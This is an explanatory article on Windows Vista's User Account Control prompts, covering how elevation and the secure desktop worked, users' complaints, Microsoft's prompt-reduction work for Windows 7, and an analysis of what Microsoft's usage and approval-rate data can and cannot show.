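# Windows Vista's User Account Control prompts and their redesign in Windows 7

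## How User Account Control worked and why it asked for approval

User Account Control (UAC) is the part of Microsoft Windows that runs programs with ordinary rights and asks the user before giving any of them administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer. Microsoft introduced it in 2007 with Windows Vista. It asked for approval through a dialog box that dimmed the screen and blocked all other work until the user answered. People complained that the box appeared too often, and they approved about nine in ten requests. Microsoft then reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7, after finding that more than two in a session irritated people. Current Windows still uses the same basic mechanism, which Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes. The design problem has returned with AI coding agents, which stop to ask a person before they act.

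### Administrators by default

Windows 95 and Windows 98 had no user security model, so any program could change anything on the machine. Windows NT, the line Microsoft built for businesses, separated administrators from standard users, who could not make system-wide changes without an administrator's credentials. But NT made everyone an administrator by default, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*, and the Windows XP setup wizard made every account it created an administrator too.

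People could use standard accounts on Windows XP, but they needed administrator rights to install a printer or change the time zone. The time zone was restricted because XP did not distinguish it, though it only affects how the clock displays, from the system time, on which security protocols rely. The Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich wrote in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* that some companies had moved their desktop staff to standard accounts but had to leave travelling staff as administrators solely so that they could change the time zone.

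Few home users had any reason to try working without administrator rights. Ben Fathi, who ran core operating-system development at Microsoft, reported in *User Account Control* that 75% of machines outside businesses and families with parental controls had a single account with full administrator rights. His data came from the first half of 2008, so the figure does not strictly describe the years before Vista, but the causes he gave predate it. Windows needs at least one administrator, so it made the first account one, and people expected to be in control of their own computer. In *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, the security engineer Jesper Johansson estimated that over 90% of Windows users ran with administrator rights.

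Nearly everyone used Windows as an administrator, so developers wrote programs for administrator accounts. A program that saved its settings in the Program Files folder, or in the system-wide part of the registry (the Windows settings database), worked for an administrator but failed for a standard user. Other programs would not start unless the user belonged to the administrators group. Such programs gave people a reason to remain administrators, which left developers with little chance to notice the problem. Malware that got onto the machine also had administrator rights, so it could alter system settings, disable the antivirus software and read other users' files.

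### One installation, step by step

Windows Vista made the first account on a new computer a protected administrator, an administrator account whose programs ran with standard rights until the user approved higher ones. Accounts added later were standard users by default.

At logon, Windows records a user's account, groups and privileges in a data structure called a token. When a program tries to open a file or setting, Windows compares the token with the permissions on that item. A protected administrator receives two tokens: one with full administrator rights, and a filtered copy that keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer. The filtered token still lists the administrator groups, but Windows uses them only to deny access. If Windows deleted those groups instead, the filtered account could open files that bar administrators. Windows starts the desktop with the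 filtered token, and every program launched from the desktop inherits it, so the browser and the mail program run as though a standard user had started them. A standard user receives only the basic token.

When the user double-clicks setup.exe, Windows has to determine whether the program needs administrator rights. Programs written for Vista declare this in a manifest, which is descriptive data that accompanies the program, and Windows also checks a database of known older programs. An old installer may have neither a manifest nor a database entry. If a 32-bit program has no declaration, Vista looks for likely signs of an installer, such as the words "setup", "install" or "update" in the file name and version information, or byte sequences left by common installer kits. In this example, the file name is enough for Vista to treat the program as an installer.

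Elevation is Microsoft's term for giving a program administrator rights for a task. To request approval, a system service launches a small program called Consent.exe, which takes a picture of the screen, fades it, switches to a separate desktop and shows the faded picture there behind the elevation prompt. This separate desktop, called the secure desktop, also hosts the Windows logon screen. Only trusted system processes can run there, so nothing with the user's own level of rights can reach it.

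The secure desktop protects against forgery. Microsoft's *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop* describes two attacks by malware already running in the user's account. In one, the malware starts its own installer, waits for the prompt and covers it with a copy that names Windows Update as the program requesting approval. In the other, it hides the real mouse pointer and draws a fake one some distance away, so that a user who aims at the button to cancel clicks the one to allow instead. Both attacks need access to the desktop where the prompt appears.

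Malware can still draw an imitation of the dimmed screen on the ordinary desktop. If the imitation has only a Continue button, clicking it has no effect because Windows receives no approval. An imitation that asks for a password is more dangerous. Russinovich warned that malware could capture an administrator's credentials this way and use them to infect the administrator's account. Microsoft acknowledged that the capture was possible but said other protections in Windows limited what the malware could do with the password.

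The prompt comes in two forms. A protected administrator sees a consent prompt with Continue and Cancel buttons. A standard user sees a credential prompt and has to supply an administrator's password, smart card PIN or fingerprint. Microsoft's engineers call this second case "over the shoulder" elevation because a parent or technician often types the password. An employer can also set Windows to refuse all elevation requests from standard users automatically.

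If the user cancels, the installer does not run, and Windows returns an access-denied error to the program that tried to start it. If the user clicks Continue or enters a valid password, the system service starts setup.exe as a new process with the full administrator token, and the ordinary desktop comes back. Any program the installer launches inherits the same token without another prompt. The approval lasts for that run only, so opening setup.exe again brings up another prompt.

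A single click gives a program broad approval. The dialog identifies the file that will run but not what the file will do with administrator rights. The identification is also not always reliable. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich described malware that waits for the user to open an unsigned setup.exe and swaps in a malicious file of the same name. The prompt looks identical, so even a user who reads it carefully could approve the wrong file. Russinovich considered elevations a convenience, and Microsoft did not count them as a security boundary, meaning a barrier it commits to making malware-proof.

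### Which tasks prompted, and what the colours meant

Installers were only part of it. Microsoft listed these among the tasks that needed elevation in Vista:

- installing or removing programs, device drivers, Windows updates and ActiveX controls (small programs that run inside a web page);
- adding or removing a user account, changing an account's type, and setting up parental controls;
- opening the Windows Firewall control panel, configuring Remote Desktop or Automatic Updates, scheduling automated tasks, and changing some of UAC's own settings;
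- copying or moving files into the Program Files or Windows folders, restoring backed-up system files, and browsing another user's folder.

Some of these tasks are rare and consequential, but a person setting up a computer might do others, like opening the firewall panel or moving a file, several times in an afternoon. Microsoft had already removed the need for administrator rights from some tasks while developing Vista. A standard user could change the time zone, connect to a wireless network or alter the power settings without a prompt, and Russinovich also listed critical Windows updates as exempt.

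Vista also avoided prompts for many older programs that tried to write to protected folders. Windows redirected the writes to private copies in the user's profile, and the programs continued as if the original writes had succeeded. Microsoft regarded this as a stopgap until developers corrected their software.

A small shield icon marked the buttons and links that would lead to a prompt because, according to Microsoft's design guide *User Account Control*, administrators who cannot predict when a task needs elevation are more likely to consent when they should not. By the same logic, users should be wary of a prompt they did not trigger, as the Microsoft program manager who introduced the secure desktop advised in a post. A reader replied that people would instead connect the request with whatever program they had open and approve it.

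The prompt had a banner whose colour depended on the program's publisher. Windows identified the publisher from the program's digital signature, a cryptographic mark that lets it verify who issued the program and that nobody has altered it since. Microsoft's *What do the colors in the elevation dialog mean?* explains the colours, with advice ranging from "Remain calm" for blue-green to "Run away" for red.

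| Banner | Program | Wording of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-green | A component of Windows | Windows needs your permission to continue |
| Grey | Signed, but not part of Windows | A program needs your permission to continue |
| Yellow | Publisher not confirmed | An unidentified program wants access to your computer |
| Red | Blocked | This program has been blocked |

The colours showed how much information Windows had about a program's origin, not whether the program was safe. Many older applications had no signature, so a harmless old utility and a piece of malware could both produce a dialog with a yellow banner, a generic icon, a file name and the words "Unidentified Publisher".

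### Two purposes, one of them aimed at developers

Fathi named two problems that Microsoft meant UAC to solve. Users did not know when software was making system-level changes, and software did not work across the different types of account. The prompt addresses the first problem by informing users of a change and letting them refuse it. This helps only if users read the prompt and can judge what it describes.

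To get software working without administrator rights, Microsoft had to change developers' behaviour. Once all accounts ran with standard rights by default, a company whose program demanded administrator rights had to either rewrite it or let its customers face a prompt each time they opened it. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reported that David Cross, a manager on the team that developed UAC, told a security conference in April 2008, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious." Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and software companies to stop requiring it, and Cross said that it had needed "a heavy hammer". The prompts put pressure on software companies by interrupting their customers, so UAC could succeed in reforming software even if no user read the prompts.

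Russinovich gave priority to getting developers to stop writing programs that needed administrator rights. He said the elevation prompt existed mainly for convenience. If people had needed to switch to a separate administrator account to install a program, most would have switched once and stayed there, and developers would have gone on writing for administrators. He used similar reasoning to defend the lack of a list on which users could exempt programs they opened every day, an omission they had complained about since Vista's beta. With such a list, he argued, a developer could have the installer add its own program and leave the code as it was. The policy makes sense as pressure on developers, but repeated prompts from a familiar program give users no new information and get them used to clicking Continue.

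Johansson hoped that the two purposes would eventually converge. As developers corrected their programs, prompts would become rarer, and users would consider the remaining ones more carefully. "Or so the theory goes," he added. He had reason to be cautious, because Windows users had learned to dismiss dialogs well before Vista. They saw too many, the messages were useless, and the manuals for new devices often told them to click yes to the security warning.

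### Habituation and reflexive approval

Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues define it as "decreased response to repeated stimulation". In a field experiment described in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), they followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw privacy warnings. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less over that time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, which suggests that seeing the same design repeatedly caused much of the decline. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues raise the possibility that the effect also spreads between kinds of message, so that people who have tuned out everyday notifications may pay less attention to security warnings too.

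Reflexive approval is the act of clicking Continue from habit, without judging the request. Habituation makes it more likely, but either can occur without the other. A user who barely notices the prompts may still stop at an odd one and cancel it. Another may reflexively approve the first elevation prompt they ever see, because they have learned from years of other dialog boxes that clicking yes lets them get on with their work. Whether an approval was reflexive cannot be determined from the click alone, because a person who has just opened setup.exe to install a program has a good reason to click Continue and will usually do so whether or not they read the prompt.

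## Complaints about the prompts and Microsoft's first responses

Test versions of Vista were drawing complaints by the spring of 2006, when Microsoft still called the feature User Account Protection. The reviewer Paul Thurrott installed Firefox and then tried to drag two leftover icons, the setup file and a shortcut, to the Recycle Bin. Windows displayed a message that he lacked permission. When he clicked Continue, a second dialog appeared, requesting approval for a "File Operation". That April, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted Thurrott at length in *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings* and predicted that users would stop reading such boxes and click through them from muscle memory. He also quoted the developer Rick Strahl, who admitted he had already started doing this during his short time with Vista.

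Deleting a desktop shortcut became the standard example in complaints about the prompts, but this prompt had a technical reason. Installers often put shortcuts on a desktop shared by every account on the computer, so that new users get them too. Deleting one removes it for everyone, although it looks like an icon on the user's own desktop.

Andrew Jaquith, a Yankee Group analyst, tested a December build and called it "far too chatty and annoying for everyday use" (Naraine, 2006, *Can Microsoft Make Vista Less Annoying?*). He had to give consent or credentials just to open pages of the Control Panel.

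Steve Hiskey, Microsoft's lead program manager for UAC, agreed with the complaint in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* on 1 June 2006, writing, "There are simply too many elevations." RC1 was Release Candidate 1, a near-final version due that September. His team had expected many prompts while people set up their machines and far fewer after the first few days. He worried that people would turn UAC off if it annoyed them. One of his readers, whose copy of Visual Basic 6 needed elevation, had already done so. Each prompt took two or three seconds to appear and made the reader's screen flicker.

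Testers asked why Windows prompted them for permission when they had just double-clicked the program themselves. Hiskey answered that Windows lets programs send keystrokes on a user's behalf, which speech-input software needs, so it cannot tell whether a person or malware is opening a program.

He also explained why users could not exempt Windows's own tools from the prompts. If someone exempted the Management Console so that device settings opened without a prompt, malware could start the console with instructions to create an administrator account. Microsoft also rejected approvals that lasted a whole session. BetaNews' *Vista Account Protection Being 'Refined'* (2006) contrasted Vista with Apple's Mac OS X, which it described as remembering the password until the user logged off. Russell Humphries of Microsoft replied that this could make attacks possible, even if the chance was minimal.

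### Shims and Release Candidate 1

Hiskey's team planned to change Windows, work around faults in existing programs, and persuade software companies to fix the rest. The workarounds were compatibility shims, which are sets of rules and code that Windows applies to a particular program or group of programs. In Hiskey's example, a program checks the version of Windows and stops if it does not recognise it. The shim reports the version as Windows XP, so the program keeps running.

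A popular web-camera program and the automatic updater for Microsoft Messenger had both caused an elevation prompt every time the user logged on. Users who followed Microsoft's advice to cancel prompts they had not triggered would have cancelled a harmless updater at each logon, while those who approved it would have got used to accepting requests they had not made. By Beta 2, the test version current when Hiskey wrote, Microsoft had applied shims (compatibility fixes) that let both programs run with standard rights and without the prompt.

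Microsoft could shim only the programs it knew about. Hiskey asked testers to report problem programs, and the team reviewed anonymous data from Beta 2 each week to see what was causing prompts. Once Microsoft had shimmed a program, its developer also had less reason to fix it.

For Release Candidate 1, the team reviewed the elevations in Windows one at a time. Alex Heaton of Microsoft listed the results:

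- Administrators could delete shortcuts from the shared desktop without a prompt, and users could copy files to a newly formatted drive without one.
- The firewall page and some other parts of the Control Panel no longer prompted when opened.
- Creating a network connection and installing devices produced fewer prompts.
- Windows blocked all elevations during logon.
- If Windows could not link a request to the window in use, it highlighted the request in the taskbar and left the user's work uninterrupted.

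Some of these changes separated the harmless part of a task from the risky part. For example, users could now view their firewall settings without approval. Hiskey's team treated updates similarly. A standard user could install all the critical updates together but still needed approval to remove one or choose among them, so malware using the same route could only install the full set, which would make the computer safer.

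Greg Sullivan, a Microsoft product manager, told GCN (2006) that the company had been "pretty draconian" in the earlier builds. Heaton wrote that users now received no prompts most times they used Vista, but he published no figures. Some testers had already changed their minds about the feature. Mark Minasi (2006) recalled in *Vista 2007's User Account Control Examined* that in January he had thought the "irritating" feature had to go, but by late August he considered it useful.

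### After the launch

Complaints continued after Vista went on sale. In *Microsoft Windows Vista's Nine Most Annoying Features*, Lance Ulanoff described clicking through several windows to change the time on his computer and then getting an elevation prompt. Microsoft had let users change the time zone without administrator rights, but not the time, a distinction few users would have known about.

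Apple first broadcast a television advertisement about the prompts on 5 February 2007, according to MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007). A bodyguard stands behind the actor who plays a PC and repeatedly asks "Cancel or Allow". The PC says he could turn the bodyguard off, but then he would get no warnings. Apple sold a competing product and had reason to exaggerate, so the advertisement is mainly evidence that Apple expected viewers to recognise the complaint.

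In *Windows Vista Diary*, the reviewer Alexander Wolfe (2007) thought the advertisement identified a real fault. He compared UAC to the boy who cried wolf and wrote that most users ignored the prompts, though he offered no measurements. He wanted alerts graded by seriousness, whereas the colours of Vista's banners were based only on the information Windows had about a program's publisher. Wolfe also thought the argument over UAC was distracting from Vista's better security features, such as its stronger firewall and disk encryption.

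Other users saw few prompts. In *The UAC is Your (Mostly Silent) Friend*, the programmer Charles Petzold (2007) wrote that he had installed Vista on three desktop machines and found UAC "virtually silent" once he was using them for writing and programming. He called Apple's advertisement one of the most dishonest commercials ever shown on American television.

Some people turned UAC off. In *Security and Usability* (2007), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin discussed one of them, Dan Cohen, who ran a start-up company. Cohen had disabled UAC on his new laptop after getting too many pop-ups, and Windows then showed him pop-ups warning that this was dangerous.

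In October 2008 Fathi published four comments from the Windows Feedback Panel, through which customers volunteered information to Microsoft. He called them representative but did not explain how he had chosen them. One person disliked having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do", the objection Hiskey had tried to answer two years earlier. Another felt they had to approve "every little thing", and a third found UAC "highly perplexing and bothersome at times".

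The writer of the remaining comment found the constant requests annoying but added that "it is good that it makes kids ask me for password". In that household, the children needed approval from someone who had not started the task and had a reason to question it. An administrator working alone approves their own requests, so no one else reviews them.

Fathi also identified a specific cause of irritation. Internet Explorer showed its own security warning before running a downloaded program, and UAC often showed another immediately afterward, so the user had to respond twice for a single action.

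### The strategy of annoying users

David Cross said at the RSA security conference in April 2008, six months before Fathi's post, that UAC was there "to annoy users". Slashdot's *Microsoft Designed UAC to Annoy Users* explained the reasoning that irritated customers would complain and software companies would then remove unnecessary demands for administrator rights. A CNET report that Smith (2008) copied to a security mailing list described a more direct effect, saying the prompts discouraged people from running the programs that triggered them at all.

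Microsoft's earlier statements only partly support this account. In 2006 Hiskey called reducing the prompts his team's "primary job" and treated users' frustration as a problem to fix. Johansson wrote that the primary purpose of UAC was to get more people running as standard users, which would force developers to adapt their programs. He denied that Microsoft had deliberately made it the most annoying feature in the history of Windows. Microsoft may have wanted other companies' programs to irritate users while it removed the prompts from Windows itself. Cross was speaking more than a year after the release and may have made the plan sound more deliberate than it was.

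The strategy burdened users, who had to stop and answer each prompt. Steve Snider, who ran a security company, told CRN that UAC caused little difficulty for office workers near their IT staff but more for mobile workers who had to install and update software. Users could not fix the programs that triggered the prompts. They could complain, use something else or switch UAC off, but switching it off removed its protection from every program.

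Developers could correct their programs, but they felt pressure to do so only if complaints reached them. The prompt was a Windows dialog on a screen that Windows had dimmed, and it did not explain that a better-written program might not have needed it. According to Slashdot's summary, Microsoft received most of the complaints. A company that had abandoned an old program might never respond, however often its remaining users saw the prompt.

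Microsoft's own software also caused many of the prompts. According to Digital Trends, Cross said that ten applications had caused 80% of them, including some made by Microsoft. Fathi later attributed about 40% of all prompts to Windows itself. The prompts from Microsoft's software put no pressure on outside companies, and Microsoft could have removed them without making customers complain first.

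Developers changed their software, and the number of programs that caused prompts fell steeply after the release. It is hard to say how much of this was due to users' annoyance, because Microsoft had also been giving developers written guidance, a tool for finding the faults and help from a travelling lab. Any of these could have led to the changes even if customers had not been irritated.

### Who was able to decide

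In October 2009 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, partly blamed Vista's poor reception on decisions that had favoured security over compatibility. Schneier replied in *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security* that the warnings were themselves a problem. He argued that they were almost always false alarms, and that people ignored them because nothing bad happened when they did. He thought that developers who did not know whether an action was safe often used a warning to pass the decision to the user, who usually had less information and expertise. In 2006 he had already argued that this also shifts the blame to the user, because Microsoft can point out that the user gave permission.

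Schneier wanted interfaces that warned people only when it mattered. He gave no count of false alarms and wrote that he had never upgraded to Vista, so his argument rests more on reasoning than on experience with the finished product.

Johansson had argued against taking such decisions away from users. He wrote that no software can determine another program's intent. A website that asks for a credit card number may be selling a book or stealing money, and only the customer can judge which, provided they have the right information. Users also know whether they started the task that triggered a prompt, which Windows cannot determine. If a prompt appears while someone is reading email, not having started the task may be reason enough to cancel it.

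Bellovin's new computer came with preinstalled software, and one of the programs asked to update itself. He had not started the update, so Microsoft's advice was to refuse, but legitimate software also updates itself, and he could not tell whether the request came from the manufacturer's program or from malware. Another prompt, which appeared while he was removing a program, did not identify the program or make clear whether Windows would uninstall or change it. He had started that task himself and still did not know what he was approving. Schneier's criticism applies strongly to both prompts. Bellovin did not put all the blame on Microsoft, because he thought part of the difficulty was inherent in asking people for permission.

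### The set-up defence

Microsoft's defenders often answered that critics were judging Vista by its first few days. In early 2009, James O'Neill argued in Microsoft's *Windows 7 and UAC* that most prompts appeared while people were setting up a machine, and that normal users doing normal things did not see them. Johansson blamed the same early experience for much of the advice to disable UAC. eWeek's *Vista Chattiness Is in the Eye (Ear?) of the Beholder* added that sending email did not cause a prompt, and that it was reasonable for installing a program or turning off the firewall to cause one.

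This fits Petzold's account, but that account assumes that users eventually finish setting up their machines. An OSNews reader objected in 2006 that regular users never do, because they are always adding and removing screen savers, themes and small free programs. Another replied that most people settle down to one or two new applications a week.

Even a short set-up period could leave the owner of a new computer with a lasting habit of approving prompts, because each request came from a program the owner wanted to install. A malicious installer that arrived months later would produce the same kind of prompt. O'Neill accepted part of this point, writing that the message loses its value for people who see it too often and routinely approve it. He still compared switching it off to taking the battery out of a smoke alarm because you keep burning the toast.

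### How far to trust the complaints

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, suspected that many complaints were out of date. In Microsoft's *UAC BS* (2007), he recounted a conversation with an acquaintance who said prompts appeared "all the time". When Howard pressed him for an example, the man said he saw them when he logged on, but Microsoft had blocked logon prompts before the release. Howard himself saw about two prompts a day.

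Howard's acquaintance was no doubt irritated, but he was wrong about the cause. Howard's readers gave better examples. One had disabled UAC after build scripts, which automate the assembly of software, made him enter his password more than five times in a row. Another objected that the Computer Management tool required elevation as soon as it opened, before the user had changed anything, and suggested moving the prompt to the button that applied the changes. With complaints like these, an engineer can check the cause and perhaps remove it, as Microsoft had done with the shortcuts and the firewall page.

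Neither kind of complaint shows how often a typical user saw a prompt. Beta testers and reviewers install and reconfigure more software than most people, and someone who rarely sees a prompt has little reason to write about it. Some people who never complained may not have had UAC running. A reader who had demonstrated Vista in a Best Buy store told Howard that every display machine with the shop's screen saver had UAC turned off.

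The complaints provide even less evidence about safety. Cohen gave up a protection because it annoyed him, but the account includes no report of a later infection. Strahl noticed himself clicking without reading, which could lead him to approve a malicious request, but he did not report having done so.

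## Microsoft's usage data on prompts and approvals

While customers were complaining about the prompts, Microsoft was counting how many appeared on their machines. Fathi published some of the results on 8 October 2008.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Distinct programs and tasks that prompted | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent prompters | 17 | 29 |
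| Prompts approved by consumer administrators | 89% | 91% |

The earlier figures describe Vista before Service Pack 1 (SP1), its first large update, which Microsoft released in early 2008. The later ones describe Vista with SP1, except for the count of programs and tasks, which comes from August 2008.

### How Microsoft collected the data

Most of the figures came from the Customer Experience Improvement Program, through which Windows sent Microsoft anonymous records of how people used it. Microsoft's *Windows Customer Experience Improvement Program and Resulting Internet Communication in Windows Vista* explains that the program was off by default. At least three days after someone first logged on, Windows showed administrators a pop-up inviting them to join, which did not keep reappearing if they ignored it. A participating computer sent its data about every 19 hours and collected nothing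 while on battery power. Employers could turn the program off on all their machines or redirect the data to their own server.

The data therefore leave out at least the first three days of a computer's use, when its owner is likely to be installing the most software. They probably understate how many prompts new owners saw.

It is harder to know whether the volunteers resembled other users. Christina Storm, who worked on Microsoft's usage data, wrote in *The Windows Feedback Program* that most people who signed up for a separate research panel were technology enthusiasts. Enthusiasts install more software, so if they were also more likely to accept the pop-up, Microsoft's figures would overstate how often typical users saw prompts. But the pop-up also reached people who would never have looked for a research panel, and Storm argued that the sample was large enough to represent every kind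 of user. A large sample reduces random error, but it does not correct for differences between people who accept and people who decline.

Microsoft's *Feedback and Engineering Windows 7* acknowledged that many people had asked whether the data were representative, and described data as an aid to judgement rather than a substitute for it. The changes over time are probably more reliable than the levels, because a constant bias would affect earlier and later figures alike.

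### How often prompts appeared

Fathi defined a session as everything that happens "from logon to logoff or within 24 hours", which OSnews took to mean whichever came first. Leaving a computer logged on for a week would count as seven sessions, and logging on and off a family computer six times in a day would count as six.

For an average user with one session a day, 50% means a prompt on three or four days a week, and 33% means two or three. But an average of 33% could come from a third of users seeing prompts every day and everyone else seeing none. Seltzer (2008), in *Learning to Love UAC*, suspected that most people stopped seeing prompts a couple of weeks after setting up their computers. He based this on his wife's PC, which she used for office work and the web. She would have needed his help to get past a prompt, and she had not asked for it in months. Fathi's figures are consistent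 with Seltzer's guess but do not confirm it.

According to CRN, Cross had said in his April 2008 talk that 66% of sessions had no prompts, so 34% had at least one, almost the same as Fathi's 33%. Seltzer specified that the 66% applied to machines with UAC turned on. Fathi did not say whether his figure excluded machines with UAC off, but this makes little difference. If 34% of sessions with UAC on had a prompt, and UAC was on in 88% of sessions, then about 30% of all sessions had one.

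Cross also said that most users saw no prompts on a typical day. That is reasonable for people with one session a day. But if each session has an independent 66% chance of having no prompts, someone who logs on three times has only a 0.66³, or about 29%, chance of seeing none that day.

Fathi gave two reasons for the fall from 50% to 33%: developers had corrected their programs, and people who had owned their computers longer were installing less software and changing fewer settings. He did not estimate how much each contributed. To separate them, Microsoft would have had to compare computers of the same age, such as those bought in early 2007 and those bought a year later, both in their second month of use.

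SP1 may have contributed little to the fall. The share of sessions with a prompt was already about a third when Cross gave his figure, within weeks of the update's general release, and many people would not yet have installed it.

### How many people kept UAC on

According to CRN, Cross said that 88% of Vista users had UAC turned on. That February, Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) had reported the same percentage, up from 84%, but of sessions rather than users. Microsoft had examined 9 million sessions from October to December 2007, excluding computers on its corporate network and test versions of Windows.

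The share of users who keep UAC on could be higher or lower than 88%, because people who log on often contribute more sessions. Suppose nine of ten people keep UAC on and log on once a day, while the tenth turns it off and logs on three times a day. UAC is then on for 90% of the people but 75% of the sessions.

Microsoft published the 88% figure to answer the magazine *Maximum PC*, whose editor had written that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". The figure is hard to reconcile with that claim, even allowing for volunteers and repeated logons. Personal impressions were a poor guide because they conflicted. One of Fathi's readers knew few Vista users who had left UAC on, while another had found very few who had turned it off.

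### How many prompts a session contained

A session with one prompt and a session with ten both count once towards Fathi's percentages. Suppose that 50 of 100 sessions have one prompt each, and later 33 of 100 have three each. The share of sessions with a prompt has fallen by about a third, but the number of prompts users answer has almost doubled, from 50 to 99.

Nothing suggests that the total rose like this in Vista. Seltzer reported that SP1 had merged some series of prompts for a single action into one, which would reduce the total. But it would not change the share of sessions with a prompt, because a session with one prompt instead of four still counts. Fathi's percentages therefore do not reflect this reduction, which users would have noticed.

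One of Fathi's readers wrote that prompts tended to come "in bursts" of about five clicks, and asked for a pause in prompts of 30 seconds or a minute after each approval. This would have helped the reader a great deal without reducing the number of sessions in Fathi's count. Microsoft later also used the share of sessions with more than two prompts, which comes closer to measuring this kind of irritation.

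Microsoft's data also counted only elevation prompts. Another reader described deleting a folder from Program Files, which took one click to confirm the deletion, another to continue in a protected folder and a third to answer UAC. The reader counted these as three prompts, but only the last was an elevation prompt.

### Which programs caused the prompts

The number of distinct programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell by 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149. Microsoft counted each one once, however many people it prompted, and counted a program and its installer separately. One of Fathi's readers mistook the figures for total prompts.

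Part of the fall may be due to how Microsoft counted. Fathi gave the larger number when describing Vista's "first several months" and the smaller one as data from August 2008. If the first count covered several months and the second only one, the first had more time to pick up rarely used programs. But more people were probably using Vista by August 2008, which would have raised the second count. Fathi did not give the length of either period or the number of computers, so the 78% is only a rough guide to how many programs developers had corrected.

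The share of sessions with a prompt fell much less, by about a third. Microsoft had described the causes of prompts as a "long tail" of a great many programs that each produced few prompts. Correcting thousands of little-used programs removes thousands of entries from the list but affects few people's sessions. A session also counts if it has even one prompt. If someone opens an old game and then the Windows device manager, and both prompt, correcting the game doesn't remove that session from the count.

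About 40% of all prompts came from Windows itself. The number of Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts rose from 17 to 29, even though SP1 had reduced the prompts from some of them, including the one that copies files. Fathi explained that outside developers had also reduced their prompts. Because the list always has 50 places, a Windows component may take the place of an outside program that drops out.

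For example, suppose a Windows tool causes 1,000 prompts a week and ranks 60th. Microsoft improves it so that it causes 800, while outside developers correct 20 of the programs above it, and all of them fall below 800. If nothing else changes, the tool moves up to 40th place while causing fewer prompts than before.

Similarly, Windows could cause fewer prompts while its share of all prompts grew. If it went from causing 400 of 1,000 prompts to 320 of 620, its share would rise from 40% to 52%. Fathi gave only one figure for the share, so his post does not show whether it rose or fell. *Microsoft Promises To Improve UAC in Windows 7* (Torrens, 2008) reported that SP1 had reduced the 40%, but Fathi had claimed only that some frequently used components produced fewer prompts. Fathi promised deeper changes to Windows components in Windows 7.

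### What an approval rate can show

Consumer administrators approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% in SP1. Fathi was concerned that they were "responding out of habit due to the large number of prompts". The approval rate does not show whether they were, because most requests may have deserved approval.

A request is legitimate here if the user would want it to go ahead after fully understanding it. If 99 requests in 100 are legitimate, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of all requests, while someone who clicks Continue every time without reading approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by one percentage point, even though only the careful user stops the unwanted requests.

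The approval rate depends on three things: the share of requests that are legitimate (*L*), the share of legitimate requests that the user approves (*a*), and the detection rate (*d*), which is the share of unwanted or dangerous requests that the user refuses:

approval rate = *L* × *a* + (1 − *L*) × (1 − *d*)

When *L* is close to 1, the second part of the sum is tiny, so the detection rate has almost no effect on the result. In the table, three users each get 1,000 prompts, 990 legitimate and 10 unwanted.

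| User | Legitimate requests approved | Unwanted requests approved | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 990 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 990 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Cancels one prompt in ten at random | 891 | 9 | 90% | 10% |

The user who cancels at random has the lowest approval rate, 90%, yet still approves nine of the ten unwanted requests. That rate also falls between Fathi's two figures. Perfectly careful users could have produced the 89% figure too, if 11% of the requests were unwanted.

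A refusal doesn't prove that the user considered the prompt carefully, either. A user might cancel because they opened the wrong program or changed their mind. They might also cancel a harmless updater because Microsoft advised refusing prompts for programs they had not started. If someone cancels an installer's prompt, then reopens the installer and approves it, their approval rate for that program is 50%, even though it ends up with administrator rights.

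The figures are also averages. If half the users approved every prompt and the other half approved 78%, and both groups saw the same number of prompts, the overall rate would be 89%.

A high approval rate would be normal even if UAC worked as Microsoft wanted. In its February 2008 post, Microsoft described an ideal in which Windows would prompt people exactly once each time they wanted to make a change that affected the whole computer. Users would approve all of those prompts, except when they slipped or changed their minds. If the warnings were almost always false alarms, as Schneier complained, then approving them was usually the right choice.

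*Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, which protects the connection to a site. These rates are far below the 89% approval rate for Windows prompts, but the comparison does not prove that Windows users were less careful. Browsers show malware warnings when there is evidence that a site is dangerous, and these warnings are rarely wrong. Windows usually showed an elevation prompt without any sign that the program was harmful.

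The detection rate matters most when malware triggers the prompt. Seltzer cited a test of security tools in which UAC prompted each time a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in the system, tried to run. Cross described the improvement as a move from "zero click" attacks to a "one click" defence. The rootkits could not get administrator rights unnoticed, but a user who approved the prompt would still have let them run. Unwanted requests like these could be so rare that even a large change in how people answered them would barely affect the overall approval rate.

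### Why approval did not fall

Fathi hoped that removing unnecessary prompts would make the critical ones easier to identify. Prompts had already become less common by SP1, but the approval rate had risen slightly.

Users may have kept approving prompts out of habit after the prompts became less frequent. One of Fathi's readers argued that it was too late to train Vista users to pay attention. The reader thought that people who moved straight from Windows XP to Windows 7 might take its rarer prompts seriously, but that Vista users would assume they were the same unnecessary requests and continue.

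The other explanation is that a larger share of the remaining requests was legitimate. However, removing prompts can also lower that share. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are unwanted and developers remove 300 prompts, all for legitimate requests. The 10 unwanted requests are now among 700, so the legitimate share falls from 99% to about 98.6%, and a careful user approves a smaller share of prompts.

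For the share of approved prompts to rise, developers and Microsoft must have removed proportionally more of the requests that people refused. These plausibly included requests for administrator rights that programs made in the background, when the user had not started anything. After developers corrected those programs, a larger share of the remaining prompts would have come from tasks that users had chosen, such as installing software.

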